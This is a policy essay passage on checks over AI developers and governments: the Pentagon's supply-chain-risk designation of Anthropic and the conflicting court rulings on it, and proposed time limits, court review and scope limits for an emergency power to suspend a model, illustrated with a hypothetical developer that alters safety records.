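Legislators can demand answers without proving that anyone broke the law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister about regulation on September 16, 2026. The government replied a week later that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any (Narayan, 2026). The committee held its first hearing on October 13. Only five weeks later, on November 18, it published recommendations that set out what was missing, though it could not order a company to change a model.

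In the United States, a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but enforcing it against an unwilling administration is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after the president he served had left office. Committees have more success with companies, which lack a president's constitutional arguments for refusing and dislike televised questioning. The new majorities in Congress could question Marlow's executives in January even if every federal agency had decided not to act against them.

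### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

A hostile government can take a power strong enough to stop a hostile developer and use it against a developer that has done nothing wrong. The nearest documented example involves a procurement law. Anthropic allowed the American military to use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused.

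On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments. The department cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, and an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor about a sensitive operation abroad. Officials said this made them doubt the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic answered that the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

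Two courts reached different results under two laws. On August 27, a federal judge in California set aside one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also held that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

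On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The 2018 law behind the exclusion covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. The majority read "manipulate" to include a developer openly training restrictions into its own model, whatever the developer's motives. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

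Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage", meant something subversive and deceptive. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind also count against the majority (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

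On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

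The department's worry is fair. A commander needs to know that software will work during an operation, and an army may choose a different supplier. But the department could have declined to use Claude without declaring it a security risk and excluding it from contractors' work for the department. The 2018 law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that he could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each use. If saving time and money is enough to meet that requirement, it will restrain hardly anyone.

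The case shows how broadly a court may read a security law once a government invokes it. But it concerned buying software, so it doesn't show what an official would do with the power to halt training. With a licensing power, the same secretary could have threatened Anthropic's entire business instead of its military contracts.

### Limits on a power to stop

The 2018 law contains several safeguards that people propose for AI. It requires a written determination, advance notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, and it lets the supplier go to court within 60 days. It also lets the agency delay the notice in urgent national security cases, as Hegseth did. Anthropic received his supporting materials 16 days after the determination, on March 19, and he refused to reconsider in June. The court held that any error in not giving advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had since made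 its case and lost. The court ruled 206 days after the determination, when the 180-day period for removing Claude had already ended.

Court approval would be a stronger check if the government needed it to keep an order in force, but requiring it before any order could be dangerous. Suppose Marlow's altered records create a 1% chance each day that a pump will fail. Waiting one day for a judge adds a 1% risk of failure, while waiting 60 days for a full hearing with experts adds about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). American surveillance law lets the attorney general start emergency surveillance and then apply to a court within seven days. An AI regulator could similarly stop a model at once and have a week to bring its evidence to a judge. The government should have to prove the fault, since Marlow can't easily prove that its model is harmless.

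Time limits are meant to keep temporary orders from becoming permanent. An order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. A hostile developer would try to hold out for those two weeks, so days when it is withholding logs should not count toward the limit. A hostile government would let the order lapse and issue another the next morning, so the law should forbid a second order based on the same evidence.

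Published reasons make an order easier to challenge, but they take time to write. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by publishing one page on the first day that states the kind of fault and what Marlow must do to end the order. The technical evidence could go to the judge. An official who wants something unrelated to safety would then have to invent a fault or put the real demand in writing.

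Requiring a second body's consent blocks more abusive orders, but also more justified ones. Suppose a regulator would issue a justified order 90% of the time and an abusive one 30% of the time, and a second body would independently consent at the same rates. Justified orders would then succeed 81% of the time and abusive ones 9%. If the president controls both bodies, the rate for abusive orders stays near 30%, and the second body adds little except delay. Consent should therefore be required only for extending an order beyond the first two weeks, and it should come from a body that the regulator's superiors don't appoint.

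The law should also limit what a regulator can order. American mine inspectors who find an imminent danger can order miners out immediately. The order lasts until the danger is gone, and the operator can contest it afterwards. An AI regulator could have a similar power to suspend a model or make Marlow return to the last version that passed its checks. It should not be able to make Marlow remove a safeguard or accept a government contract as a condition of lifting the order. This restriction would not delay the regulator in an emergency, and it would rule out demands like the one the Pentagon made of Anthropic.

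### Following one warning

Suppose California's attorney general and a federal agency receive an altered safety record on a Monday. If Marlow is hostile and both governments are honest, investigators can confirm the fault within days. Under present law, nobody can then order Marlow to withdraw the model, and Marlow would rather fight a lawsuit than do so voluntarily. The attorney general could still warn the utilities publicly. In April 2021, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told parents to stop using a Peloton treadmill after a child's death. Peloton called the warning misleading but recalled the machine 18 days later. If the regulator had an emergency power, it could suspend Marlow's model on Wednesday, and a judge could confirm the order the following week. Testers could then check a repaired version before the utilities reinstalled it.

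If the federal government is hostile, Marlow may want to withdraw the model on its own, which it can do for cities. But suppose army bases also use the model to maintain their water systems, and the department refuses to give it up. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, a developer can be a supply-chain risk even if its motives are good, so the department could call Marlow one by arguing that switching off the faulty version denies it the software's function. Marlow would then have to choose between leaving people on those bases exposed to the fault and risking exclusion from military work.

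If Marlow and the federal government are working together, federal officials will not act on their copy of the warning. The state's copy can still lead to a court case, unless Congress has overridden the state's law. The federal government might then tell the judge that the case would expose military secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit by five men who accused a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly them to be tortured. The government had intervened to claim that the case would reveal state secrets.

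A utility that has seen the altered record can switch the model off without waiting for the judge, if its contract allows that and it still employs someone who can schedule maintenance by hand.
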